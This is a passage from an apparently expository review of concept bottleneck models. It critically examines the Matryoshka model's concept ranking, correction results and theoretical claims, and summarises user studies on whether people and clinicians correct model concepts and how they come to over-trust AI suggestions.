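Correcting one finding in such a model leaves the other findings unchanged, but it can change how strongly they support each diagnosis. Suppose the model detects opacities, which the table links weakly to both pneumonia and cardiac failure. If a radiologist then enters an enlarged heart, cardiac failure becomes more likely. Because cardiac failure could explain the opacities, they become weaker evidence of pneumonia.

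Rafferty and colleagues report better diagnostic accuracy and calibration when a radiologist's table restricted the model's links than when the model learned all the links itself. The unrestricted version had learned a substantial link from a collapsed lung to the finding "unremarkable". The researchers did not test any expert corrections, simulated or real, so nobody yet knows whether the table reduces the number of findings a user has to check.

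## A fixed short list: the Matryoshka concept bottleneck model, 2026

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues published the Matryoshka concept bottleneck model, which puts all the concepts in one order before training, with the most informative first. The fixed order lets an expert know in advance which concepts will come up, which isn't possible when software picks the next question case by case. The expert starts at the top and checks as many concepts as time allows, and the model can reach a decision from those alone. It is named after Russian nesting dolls because the first 8 concepts are part of the first 16, which are part of the first 24, and so on.

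The Matryoshka ranking subtracts points for overlap between findings, which the fixed order that Koh and colleagues used for the knee X-rays did not account for.

### Ranking the concepts

The ranking builds the list one concept at a time. In each round, every remaining concept c gets the score

score(c) = I(c; y) − average of I(c; s) over the concepts s already chosen

and the concept with the highest score takes the next place. Here y is the label, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

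I(a; b) = Σ P(a, b) · ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

The sum runs over all combinations of values, and the result is zero if a and b are unrelated. Chen and colleagues call the first part of the score relevance and the second redundancy. The calculation needs only the dataset's labels, so it can run once, before any training.

Their example is a robin with the concepts "red breast" and "red chest". To put numbers on it, suppose there are four equally common species:

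| | Species that have it | Relevance | Redundancy with red breast | Score in round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 1 and 2 | 0.69 | – | (already chosen) |
| Red chest | 1 and 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Curved bill | 1 and 3 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

All three concepts are equally relevant, but a red chest adds no information once the breast colour is known, so the curved bill comes second. The red breast and curved bill together identify all four species.

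The penalty weakens as the list grows because the formula averages redundancy over all the concepts already chosen. Once ten concepts are on the list, an exact copy of one of them that is unrelated to the other nine loses at most 0.07 points. In the published bird ranking, the largest penalty is also 0.07, while relevance ranges from 0.16 to 0.69, so the order is close to what relevance alone would give.

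A concept's relevance is H(c) − H(c | y), the uncertainty about the concept minus the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. For the birds, concept labels are set at the class level, so species fixes every concept value and relevance equals the concept's entropy. The top concept's published relevance is 0.6931, or ln 2, the maximum for a yes-or-no concept. A concept can reach that maximum only if species determines it exactly and about half of the birds have it. The last of the 112 concepts, at 0.159, separates only about 7 species from the other 193.

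The ranking thus favours concepts that split the species evenly, whether or not anyone can see them. If the published concept names are right, the ninth-ranked concept is a colour under the tail, which is often in shadow. The names are doubtful, though, because they imply that half of all species have an orange bill, which is hard to believe. The formula also ignores how often the model gets a concept wrong, so a concept it always predicts correctly can still rank first and take up the expert's time.

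With image-level labels, as with the knee images, relevance would distinguish better between findings. A finding that varies widely among patients with the same grade would score lower.

Chen and colleagues report that their ranking is stable, with identical sets of the first 8, 16, 24 and 32 concepts across five random seeds. This is weak evidence, since the formula involves almost no randomness when the labels stay the same. Using labels from different annotators would be a harder test. They also trained an ordinary CBM on all 112 concepts and ranked these by the total size of their weights. The two rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.93, and correcting concepts in either order improved accuracy at nearly the same rate. So a developer who already has a trained CBM could get a similar list from its weights.

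### One network, six label predictors

A single neural network produces a raw score for every concept and puts the scores in the ranked order. On the bird data, six label predictors take these scores as input. The smallest uses only the first 8 concepts, and the others use the first 16, 24, 32, 64 and 112. Each predictor is a weighted sum with its own weights.

Everything trains together, on the total

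L = α · L_concept + Σ λ_d · L_label(d)

where L_concept is the penalty for departing from the true concept labels, L_label(d) is the penalty for wrong answers from the predictor that reads the first d concepts, and α and λ_d are weights. The first eight concepts feed all six predictors, so mistakes at every level adjust them. Concepts 65 to 112 feed only the largest. Chen and colleagues argue that this pushes the most useful information towards the front of the list.

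A second version, Efficient MCBM, replaces the six sets of weights with one. To predict from the first d concepts, it multiplies all later weights by zero. An expert can stop after any number of concepts, such as 11, instead of only at the six fixed lengths. Efficient MCBM is slightly less accurate, scoring 61.7% instead of 63.2% with 16 bird concepts and 72.9% instead of 73.2% with all 112.

Sharing one predictor saves very little memory. Six separate predictors for 200 species need 200 × (8 + 16 + 24 + 32 + 64 + 112) = 51,200 weights, and the shared version needs 22,400, but the underlying image network, Inception-v3, has more than 20 million. The main advantage of the shared version is that an expert can stop at any point.

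By default, every training batch includes all six list lengths. Picking one length at random for each batch made training about 2.35 times faster, but accuracy with 8 concepts fell from 55.5% to 25.7%. Accuracy with 64 concepts did not fall. The 8-concept figures are evidently accuracies after correction, since the uncorrected shared version reaches only 38.3% with 8 concepts.

### What sixteen checks achieve on the birds

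A simulated expert supplied the true values. In the table, "matched" means the label predictor uses only the corrected concepts, and "full" means the largest predictor uses the corrected concepts and the model's scores for the other concepts.

| Concepts in the prefix | Correct species, no correction | After correction, matched | After correction, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.9% | 55.5% | – |
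| 16 | 63.2% | 88.7% | 83.0% |
| 24 | 70.3% | – | – |
| 32 | 71.8% | 98.5% | 91.9% |
| 64 | 73.2% | 99.5% | – |
| 112 | 73.2% | 100% | – |

The corrected figures for 8, 64 and 112 concepts come from the shared-weight version, whose results for 16 and 32 are almost the same as those in the table.

Before any correction, the last 80 concepts add less than two percentage points of accuracy. A hospital or a bird survey with a similar model could drop most of its list and lose little accuracy. The model trained for all lengths at once was slightly worse than one trained only for 16 concepts, which reached 65.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the single-length model is freer to distort its concepts to predict the label.

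All these figures are lower than those of the 2020 bird models, which identified 76% to 80% of the photographs without help. The new paper's versions of the older independent and sequential models reached only about 70%, so the comparisons within the paper are more informative than the absolute numbers.

After correction, 16 concepts are enough for 88.7% accuracy. With class-level labels, the matched predictor then receives the same 16 values for every photograph of a species, so it gets either all of that species' photographs right or all of them wrong. The 88.7% therefore means that it classifies about 177 of the 200 species correctly. It gets about three species wrong with 32 concepts and one with 64. These accuracies no longer depend on the individual photographs and measure only how well the species can be told apart by their rows in a table of concept values.

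The full predictor reads 96 more scores than the matched predictor, yet it does 5.7 points worse with 16 corrections and 6.5 points worse with 32. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of yes-or-no values from the expert and graded scores from the model, which the full predictor was not trained on. Koh and colleagues described the same problem with unfamiliar inputs in 2020. Anyone building such a system can avoid the mixture by using a predictor that reads only the concepts the expert has checked.

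Ignoring the unchecked concepts lowers accuracy when the expert checks only a few. With all 112 uncorrected scores, the shared-weight model identifies 72.9% of the photographs. If an expert verifies the first 8 concepts and then switches to the matched predictor, accuracy drops 17 points to 55.5%, despite her work. On the birds, the short list starts to improve on the uncorrected scores somewhere between 8 and 16 verified concepts.

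She also finds few errors. The model predicts the first 16 concepts with 93.1% accuracy, so about 1.1 of them are wrong per photograph. Across the whole list, accuracy is 96.3%, or about 4.2 wrong values. The short list has a seventh of the concepts but roughly a quarter of the errors. Its accuracy is probably lower because the ranking favors concepts that split the species evenly. Always predicting "absent" would be right 96% of the time for a feature that 4% of species have, but only half the time for a feature that half of them have.

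Checking 16 concepts in each of 100 photographs takes 1,600 inspections and raises the number of correct answers from about 73 to 89. That is roughly 100 inspections for each additional correct answer. With 32 concepts per photograph, each additional correct answer takes about 127 inspections.

The main correction experiments compared the ranked order only with a random one, which is easy to beat on this dataset. Identifying one species out of 200 takes ln 200 = 5.3 nats of information. By the published figures, the first 8 ranked concepts could carry at most 5.4 nats, while 8 concepts drawn at random would carry at most about 3.5 on average, because a typical bird concept applies to only some 15% of species. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with a random order, its 8-concept predictor performed close to chance. Sorting the concepts by how evenly they divide the species would presumably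 have done far better. A direct comparison with case-by-case selection would also help, since an uncertainty rule had already halved the error of a different bird model with 12 concepts.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a way to compare models with lists of different lengths. They measure each list against the theoretical minimum, which is log₂ l yes-or-no concepts for l classes, rounded up (8 for the birds):

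concept-efficient accuracy = accuracy / (log_k m)^β

where k is the minimum, m is the number of concepts used and β, which they set to 0.25, controls how much a long list counts against the model. Applied to the uncorrected Matryoshka results, the formula gives 63.3 for 24 concepts, 63.2 for 32 and 59.6 for all 112. A designer who accepted that trade-off would stop at 24 or 32.

Zhao and colleagues shorten the list in a different way, by merging concepts that respond almost identically to the same images. They start from concepts that GPT-4o wrote for each class. Their bird model reached 70.1% accuracy and a concept-efficient accuracy of 53.3, which implies a list of about 500 concepts. Nobody will check 500 concepts for one bird, so an expert would still need an order in which to check the merged list.

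### A check on leakage

To test whether joint training had caused leakage, Chen and colleagues also trained a sequential version. It identified 72.1% of the photographs with 16 concepts and 73.8% with 112.

They conclude that the short list works because of the order of the concepts, not because of leakage. The result supports the ranking but raises doubts about joint training, which was supposed to push information towards the front of the list. With 16 concepts, the sequential version is almost nine points better than the joint one. Perhaps joint training improves the large predictors but weakens the small ones, or perhaps the two versions trained for different lengths of time.

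Sequential training also doesn't rule out leakage, although Chen and colleagues call it a "zero-leakage protocol". It stops the label from directly shaping the concept scores. But a concept predictor can still give systematically different scores to two species with the same concept value, and a label predictor trained on those scores can learn to use the difference.

### Objects and celebrity faces

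The second dataset, LAD, contains animals, fruit, vehicles and other objects. The Matryoshka model used 256 concepts for it. Without correction, accuracy rose from 7.8% with 8 concepts to 35.4% with 32, 67.3% with 64 and 97.9% with all 256, so using a short list greatly reduces accuracy here.

Correction helped even less. Accuracy started to recover only after about 125 corrections, and later still when concepts were corrected in random order, so an expert who stopped after 100 would have gained practically nothing. This is puzzling because the first 64 uncorrected scores are enough to identify two objects in three, and the true values of the same concepts should be at least nearly as useful. The label predictors may have learned to rely on the exact size of the scores, which is lost when a correction replaces a score with a yes or no.

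The LAD ranking also contains concepts that nobody could verify from an image the way a radiologist verifies a bone spur. "Tastes sweet" ranks fifth, "is expensive" seventh and "is safe" twelfth. To judge whether the fruit in a picture tastes sweet, a person has to recognise the fruit first, and by then they already know the label.

On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model had to predict whether a face was labelled "Attractive". Accuracy was near-perfect after three corrections. Chen and colleagues conclude that the remaining 37 concepts are effectively redundant and present the result as support for checking a few concepts and then stopping.

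The published concept list undermines this. CelebA has 40 attributes, and Chen and colleagues describe "Attractive" as the target and the rest as concepts, which would leave 39 concepts. But their results are for 40 concepts, and their ranking of those 40 puts "Attractive" first. If the experiment used that list, the first correction gave the model the answer. A weighted sum that also draws on other concepts might still need two or three corrections before the answer outweighed them.

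The uncorrected results fit this explanation. Accuracy was 79.4% with 8 concepts and 79.6% with 40. If one of the first 8 concepts is the label itself, the other 32 can't add any useful information. It would also be strange if three ordinary attributes, such as "Young" and "Heavy Makeup", could almost perfectly predict a label that depends so much on taste. The result can't count as evidence about effort until someone repeats the experiment without "Attractive" in the list.

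### How effort grows with the length of the list

Chen and colleagues claim that their design reduces the expected number of checks from linear to logarithmic in the number of concepts. If that were true, going from 100 concepts to 10,000 would only double the expert's work.

Their argument assumes that the expert works in levels. She checks the first k₁ concepts, and if the answer is still wrong she goes on to a prefix r times as long, and so on until the answer is right. Level i therefore costs

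kᵢ = k₁ · r^(i−1)

checks in total. The second assumption is that long searches are rare. The probability of stopping at level i is at most C · γ^(i−1), for some constant C and a decay rate γ below 1. The expected cost is then at most

E ≤ C · k₁ · (1 + rγ + (rγ)² + … + (rγ)^(L−1))

where L, the number of levels, is log_r(K/k₁) + 1. Each further level costs r times as much and is needed γ times as often, so everything depends on the product rγ.

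If rγ is below 1, the terms shrink and the sum stays below a fixed limit however long the list is. If rγ is exactly 1, every term is equal, and the cost grows with the number of levels, that is, with log K. If rγ is above 1, the last term dominates and the cost grows as K^(1 + log_r γ). (The theorem gives these as exact rates of growth, though an upper limit on the probabilities can only yield an upper limit on the cost.)

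For prefixes that double in length, effort thus grows no faster than log K only if each level is needed at most half as often as the one before, and it grows as log K when each is needed exactly half as often. The next table shows the average number of checks for prefixes that start at 8 and double, assuming the stopping probabilities follow the decay exactly.

| Decay rate γ | List of 128 concepts | List of 1,024 concepts |
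|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.50 | 21 | 32 |
| 0.9636 | 47 | 232 |

The last row uses the value that Chen and colleagues measured. For each bird photograph the model initially got wrong, they recorded the level at which correction first made the answer right. An exponential curve fitted to the results gave γ = 0.9636, but it accounts for only about half of the variation (R² = 0.48).

If γ describes the drop from one prefix to the next, with each prefix twice as long as the last, then effort grows as K^0.95, because 1 + log₂ 0.9636 = 0.95. That is nearly linear, so the measurement meant to support the claim of logarithmic growth would contradict it.

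But γ may describe the drop from one concept to the next. Each additional check would then leave 96.36% of the still-wrong cases wrong, and the average depth would be 1 / (1 − 0.9636), or about 27 concepts. That is substantially fewer than the 112 on the list, though well above log₂ 112, which is about seven.

The paper's other numbers support the second reading, in which γ applies to each concept. The largest predictor initially gets 26.8% of the photographs wrong, and after 32 corrections it gets 8.1% wrong, about 30% of the original number. A decay of 0.9636 per concept predicts 31% (0.9636³² = 0.31). The match is rougher after 16 corrections, when the observed share is 63% and the predicted share is 55%. If γ applied to doubling prefixes instead, nearly 40% of the wrong cases would need more than 32 concepts. Chen and colleagues explain the loose fit by "local long-tail spikes" from related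 attributes, which makes more sense for a curve with dozens of steps than for one with six.

The second reading supports the saving in corrections but not the theorem, which needs a decay rate for levels of growing length rather than a rate per concept. If the rate per concept stayed at 0.9636 for lists of any length, the expected number of corrections would level off at 27 as the list grew. One list of 112 concepts can't show whether the rate would stay the same. Testing that would require lists of several lengths for comparable tasks. The closest available evidence is from LAD, where a list a little over twice as long needed about 125 corrections before accuracy started to recover.

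### Who knows when to stop?

Chen and colleagues use the term "lazy verification" for a procedure in which the expert corrects the current prefix and stops once the prediction is right. A simulated expert can do this because it has the label. A person would have to know the species already to tell that the prediction was right, and so could have entered it at the start.

In practice, the expert needs some other signal for when to stop. She might check a fixed number of concepts for every case, or stop when the model's confidence passes a threshold. The expected number of checks is not 27 under either option. The first always takes the full 16 or 32, and the second works only if the confidence is trustworthy.

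The analysis also leaves out the photographs that the model identified correctly from the start, almost three quarters of the total. An expert who doesn't know which ones they are has to check them too. For every 100 photographs, checking only the 27 or so that the model got wrong would take about 27 inspections each, or some 730 in total. Checking 32 concepts for every photograph takes 3,200.

### Can more correction make the guarantee worse?

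A second theorem puts an upper limit on the error after the expert has corrected the first k concepts:

P(error) ≤ ½ · [H(Y) − I(Y; C_k)] + √(ε/2)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anything is known, and C_k is the list with its first k values corrected. The term ε measures how much the corrected lists differ from those in training. Chen and colleagues argue that each further correction can only add information about the label, so the limit never rises, and in this sense they call stopping at any depth "safe".

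The claim that each correction adds information fails when scores leak. Suppose two equally common species both have a white belly, but the model gives the belly a score of 0.9 for one species and 0.7 for the other. The difference reflects something else in the photographs, yet the label predictor can use it to identify the species exactly. If an expert then corrects both scores to the true value, 1, the predictor can no longer distinguish the two species. Information about the label falls from one bit to zero, and the limit on the error, leaving ε aside, rises from 0 to ½. The actual error rises by the same amount, since the model can only guess.

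The step would hold if every score were a noisy copy of the true concept value and carried no other information about the label. Leakage violates that assumption. Chen and colleagues acknowledge leakage and say that ε absorbs it, but ε also depends on k. Their proof that the limit never rises covers only the first term, and the second can grow while the first shrinks.

The second term may make the theorem's limit on the error useless. ε is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the corrected lists from the training lists. The model's scores vary continuously, so a value of exactly 1 has zero probability in training. The divergence is then infinite, and so is the limit on the error.

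Chen and colleagues also make a smaller mistake in the units. The first term relies on Hellman and Raviv's inequality, which holds when information is measured in bits, but they state it in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. For a fair coin toss with no clues, the nat version would cap the error rate at 0.35, even though guesses are wrong half the time. Changing the units fixes this mistake, but not the claim about further corrections.

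Even if the limit fell with every correction, the error could rise while staying below it, so the theorem doesn't rule out the intervention harm that Verghese and colleagues measured. The bird results do show that, with perfect answers and matched predictors, accuracy was on average much higher after 16 and 32 corrections than before.

### What the short list leaves to other people

Chen and colleagues tested the model only on benchmarks of visual attributes, and they ask for further validation before anyone uses it in clinics or other high-stakes settings. They expect that tasks whose information is spread thinly over many concepts may need far more checking. They accept that missing, biased or ambiguous concepts would limit the model's accuracy and the value of correcting it.

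A fixed list makes that last point more important. If experts look only at the first 16 concepts, nobody routinely sees the other 96, and a mislabelled concept near the top affects every case. The ranking can't reveal such an error because it is based on the labels as given. Similarly, when the CelebA list included "Attractive", which was also the prediction target, the ranking put it first because it was a good predictor of itself.

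Chen and colleagues write in their discussion of broader impact that making correction easier "does not remove the need for dataset and concept-set auditing". They warn that biased annotations, an incomplete concept list or too much trust in imperfect concept predictions could still lead to unfair or unsafe decisions. They say the model can reduce the burden of verification but does not replace expert review, fairness evaluation or an assessment of the risks of a particular deployment.

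## What people did when they could correct the concepts

The Matryoshka results assume an expert who inspects every concept on the short list and makes no mistakes. Two research teams have tested correctable models with real people. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments with 705 members of the public. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment with 12 dermatology clinicians and another with 104 blackjack players. In all four experiments, at least a third of the people who could correct the model never did.

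### Emails and sparrows

In one of the online experiments, participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they judged whether a photo showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Bogani and colleagues chose the two tasks for contrast. Most people know emails better than sparrows, but whether an email has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion, whereas anyone can see whether a sparrow's chest is striped.

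Each model had only six concepts, because earlier research suggested that people find long lists impractical. Every participant classified ten items without learning whether the answers were right. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. One group worked without the model, and another saw only its label. A third group also saw six boxes showing which concepts the model had detected. The fourth could also click the boxes. A click switched a concept to its opposite and updated the model's label, and a second click restored the original value.

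| Share of right answers | No support | Label only | Label and concepts | Label and correctable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

The model alone would have scored 80%, so the best-supported groups did slightly better than the model and clearly better than unaided people. On the emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three did not differ significantly from each other. On the sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group. Being able to correct concepts as well as see them made no difference on the emails and added one point on the sparrows, which is well within chance.

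Most of the benefit came from items that the model got right. Participants with correctable concepts identified 89% of those sparrows, compared with 74% for the unaided group. On the sparrows that the model got wrong, they scored 60%, while the overall figures imply that unaided people scored roughly 70%. That gap could be chance, but nothing suggests that correctable concepts helped people catch the model's mistakes better than they would have without the model. On the emails, people who saw the concepts resisted wrong labels better than people who saw only the label (68% against 55%), but no better than people with no support.

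The unaided group in the sparrow experiment is an imperfect baseline. Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 were in the unaided group and only 9 were in the group that could correct concepts. The researchers suspect that unaided participants overlooked the instructions hidden on the screen because they had no other text to read there. If the unaided participants who remained were unusually attentive, the experiment understates how much the model helped. The researchers also stopped assigning people fully at random after the first 400 so they could fill the depleted groups, but an analysis of those 400 alone gave the same results.

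### Most of the wrong concepts stayed wrong

The instructions told participants to adjust the boxes to match their own judgement even when they agreed with the model's label. They mostly didn't.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts that participants changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concepts that participants changed | 9% | 5% |
| Participants who never changed any | 31 of 87 | 30 of 86 |
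| Average number of changes per person, over ten items | 6.9 | 9.6 |

People were far more likely to change a wrong value than a right one, so they weren't clicking at random. But they left about two-thirds of the wrong sparrow concepts and more than three-quarters of the wrong email concepts unchanged. This was only partly because some people never clicked. Without those people, the share of wrong concepts corrected rises to roughly half for the sparrows and a third for the emails, assuming that people who clicked and people who didn't saw similar numbers of errors.

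The correct values for the email concepts are themselves uncertain. Language models labelled the dataset's emails, working from expert-annotated examples. When two of the researchers independently labelled the experiment's emails, they agreed on only 74% of the concept values, compared with 90% for the sparrows. Some of the changes participants made to "right" email concepts were probably reasonable disagreements. Others may have been experiments, since the instructions also invited people to click on boxes to see what would happen.

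These rates are bad news for a short list. Six concepts is fewer than the smallest Matryoshka prefix, and people still left most of the errors in place. The changes to right values matter too, because most values on a good list are right. If people change a share r of the wrong values and a share s of the right ones, their changes reduce the number of errors only when the share of values that are wrong exceeds

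s / (r + s)

This threshold is 0.05 / 0.38, or about 13%, with the sparrow rates and about 29% with the email rates. On the Matryoshka model's 16-concept list, only about 110 of the 1,600 values (6.9%) for 100 bird photographs were wrong. People who behaved like the sparrow participants would fix about 36 of them but make about 75 correct ones wrong, so the list would become less accurate.

This rough calculation assumes that people leave their changes in place, and that they would treat a list with few errors as they treated one with many. An experienced birdwatcher would surely make fewer correct values wrong than someone who had just seen three example pictures of each species. Still, the calculation shows why the rate of wrong changes, which simulated corrections can't measure, deserves as much attention as the rate of right ones.

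### Did the corrections help?

On the sparrows, participants answered correctly in 88% of the trials in which they changed at least one concept, and in 79% of the others. On the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Excluding the people who never clicked raised the sparrow group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, just enough for a significant advantage over the people who saw only the label.

Self-selection may explain part of this result. People who click may be more careful, and careful people classify more sparrows correctly with or without boxes. Bogani and colleagues accept this but argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, because excluding non-clickers did not bring a comparable improvement on the emails.

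Their reply is weaker than it sounds, because leaving out the non-clickers raised the estimates in both experiments. The odds of a right answer rose from 1.98 to 2.69 times those of unaided people on the sparrows, and from 1.65 to 2.04 times on the emails. The increase was smaller on the emails, but carefulness might also matter less for a familiar task.

An analysis in the supplement addresses this worry better. Among people who clicked at least once, the odds of a right answer were still nearly three times as high in sparrow trials with a change as in trials without one. The analysis allowed for differences between participants and between photographs, so a general tendency to be careful can't easily explain this result. But a person might look harder at some photographs than at others, and so both click more and answer better on those. Comparing everyone who could click with everyone who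 could only look avoids this problem, and the difference between those groups was one point.

Bogani and colleagues suggest that correction works better when people are unsure of the answer and the concepts are easy to see, as with the sparrows. Results in their supplement suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the email model had little to gain from correction. Giving its label predictor the dataset's true concept values, as perfect correction would, raised accuracy on the test emails only from 92.3% to 93%. For the sparrows, true values raised accuracy from 81.4% to 100%. The emails in the experiment included a higher share of the model's mistakes than the test set did, so corrections may have helped a little more there. But a developer who sees figures like those for the emails should not expect much from correction, however willing and able the users are.

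Judged by the species-level labels, the sparrow model's published precision and recall imply that nearly four in ten of its concept values were wrong on the test images of the two species. The concept names may have been part of the problem. The concept shown to participants as "crested head", defined as a small tuft of feathers, was "brown crown" in the training data, and "warm-coloured eyebrow" was the colour of the nape, the back of the neck. Someone who correctly switches off "crested head" for a Savannah sparrow with flat head feathers is therefore telling the label predictor that the bird has no brown crown, which counts as evidence for the wrong species. Some accurate answers therefore entered the model as errors, though the experiment can't show how many.

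Correcting the model did not make people trust it more in these experiments. Those who had clicked agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a human novice. The groups did not differ on the other seven trust questions. Seeing a model get simple things wrong would be a good reason to give it the lower rating.

An exploratory analysis of the sparrow data suggests that concept errors can also make people distrust a model when it is right. Among people who could only look at the boxes, those who saw more concept errors seemed more likely to reject a correct label. People who could fix the boxes showed no such tendency. The difference between the two groups was barely significant, and no photograph in the analysis had more than two concept errors, so the finding needs a proper test.

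### Twelve dermatology clinicians

Furby and colleagues recruited 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each looked at ten photographs and decided whether the lesion was a malignant melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model offered a second opinion based on 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", shown in a scrollable list. Each concept had a slider that the clinicians could move between 0 and 1, and the model's diagnosis updated as they moved it. Half of the clinicians also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction.

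Seven of the clinicians made 93 changes in total, and five made none. Two people made nearly 60 of the changes. The published averages imply that the clinicians changed concepts in about 32 of the 120 cases. Only 44 of the changes switched a concept between present and absent, and only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues classed about half of the changes as attempts to fix an error. The rest looked like exploration, with clinicians moving a slider partway or back and forth to see how the diagnosis would change.

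The clinicians who made changes diagnosed 78.6% of their cases correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who made none (p = 0.46). With so few people, the comparison can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Both groups did better than the model, which was right on seven of the ten photographs. But every clinician had the model's help, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done as well without it. Bogani and colleagues make the same criticism and add that, without a group that saw only the label, nobody can separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of correcting them.

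The paper also repeats the standard correction experiment from 2020, using the clinicians' values instead of an oracle's. The corrected concepts mostly agreed with the dataset's labels at least as well as the model's own predictions had, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not become more accurate. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighs concepts differently from people.

The concept list may be just as much the cause. The model was trained on SkinCon. In Shin and colleagues' tests on that dataset, an error of about 29% remained even with every concept corrected, so a few accurate changes by a dermatologist can't be expected to fix the diagnosis.

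Clinicians with saliency maps made only 11 of the 93 changes, but they diagnosed 81.7% of their cases correctly, compared with 75.0% for those without maps. The difference in accuracy may be due to chance (p = 0.09), but it suggests that the number of corrections is a poor measure of how well an expert oversees a model. An expert can notice that a concept is wrong and discount the model's diagnosis without moving a slider.

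### Blackjack and misplaced trust

The blackjack experiment had more people, and every hand had an unambiguous right answer, since a published strategy chart gives the best move. Its 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games, the first without the model. The model read the cards from an image and recommended a move. Its concepts were facts about the table, such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Some players had a model that was right 98.9% of the time in testing, and others had one that was right 81.3% of the time because it had learned from aces and sevens drawn in a different style.

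Of the 52 players who could change concepts, 23 made a total of 243 changes. The table shows how often players without saliency maps chose the best move.

| | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Correctable concepts, player made no changes | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Correctable concepts, player made changes | 83.8% | 84.3% |

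Each of the eight groups had 13 people, and Furby and colleagues split the groups with correctable concepts again by whether players had used the feature. Individual figures in this table are therefore unreliable, but the pattern is plausible. Players who changed concepts played better when the model often misread the cards, and slightly worse when it hardly ever did. Across all groups, their advantage was not significant. Players did learn where to look, changing correctly predicted concepts less often as the games went on but still making about two changes per move when the model had misread something.

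Players also agreed with the model more after changing its concepts. The published percentages correspond to 60 moves on which someone made a change. Players' choices matched the model's original recommendation on 46 of these moves and its final recommendation on 50. With the accurate model, though, the changes tended to lower the quality of the recommendations, so players were agreeing more often with advice they had made worse. Furby and colleagues describe this as a risk of over-trust.

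This could happen, for example, if a player wants to stand, the model recommends another card, and the player adjusts the total until the model recommends standing. The model's new recommendation gives the player no new evidence. A doctor could do the same by raising a doubtful concept until the model's diagnosis matches a first impression. The record would then show an expert and a model reaching the same conclusion, even though it came only from the expert's opinion.

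Furby and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion about the dermatology clinicians, whose behaviour they take as a sign that correction helps experts match their trust to the model's real accuracy. When clinicians made no changes, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the photographs. When they did make changes, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. But clinicians probably moved the sliders because they already disagreed with the model, which would produce the same difference.

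The paper also reports that agreement rose by almost 13 points after the clinicians' changes. That figure counts a match with any diagnosis the model gave, including the original one, so it could not fall. Agreement with the model's final diagnosis was 65.6%, the same as before the changes.

### Practising experts in newer studies

Researchers who build correctable medical models still mostly simulate the clinician. *NeRD* (2026) reports a "clinician intervention" experiment on skin lesions in which every correction came from the dataset's annotations. The experiment corrected only cases in which the model had got both the diagnosis and at least one concept wrong, so, like lazy verification, it requires knowing the answers in advance. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), which applies concept models to breast and lung images, states this limitation more openly, describing its correction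 test as an oracle analysis and recommending trials in which radiologists choose what to review.

Studies with practising clinicians have more often tested whether people benefit from seeing a model's reasons. *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (2024) tested a concept bottleneck model designed to help hospital staff capture standard ultrasound views of a fetus. One user found it helpful to see which anatomical landmarks were visible, another was neutral about the explanations, and two struggled to tell what an image lacked when there was no explanation. After the session, one participant went through saved screenshots and checked the model's explanations to pick the best images for the report, which was a form of verification but did not correct any concepts.

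The larger studies found modest benefits. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions) of 79.9% with a model's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Thirty-four of them improved and 20 got worse. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians used a tool that let them explore the factors behind a patient's risk score. They became more confident but no more accurate. Senior clinicians probed the tool's reasoning more actively than junior ones, who used it more to structure their own analysis. If correction works the same way, junior clinicians may be the least likely to challenge a wrong concept, even though they most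 need protection from it.

Expertise does not reliably protect people from a wrong suggestion either. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians first judged cases alone and then reviewed the model's output, a diagnosis with no concepts they could correct. Their accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0% when the model was right and fell from 38.6% to 29.9% when it was wrong. Clinicians switched to the model's answer in 24 of the 102 assessments where they had started with the right answer and the model had the wrong one.

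An earlier experiment on mammograms found a much larger effect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists deliberately wrong suggestions on 12 of 40 cases. Even among very experienced radiologists, the share of cases rated correctly fell from 82.3% when the suggestion was right to 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

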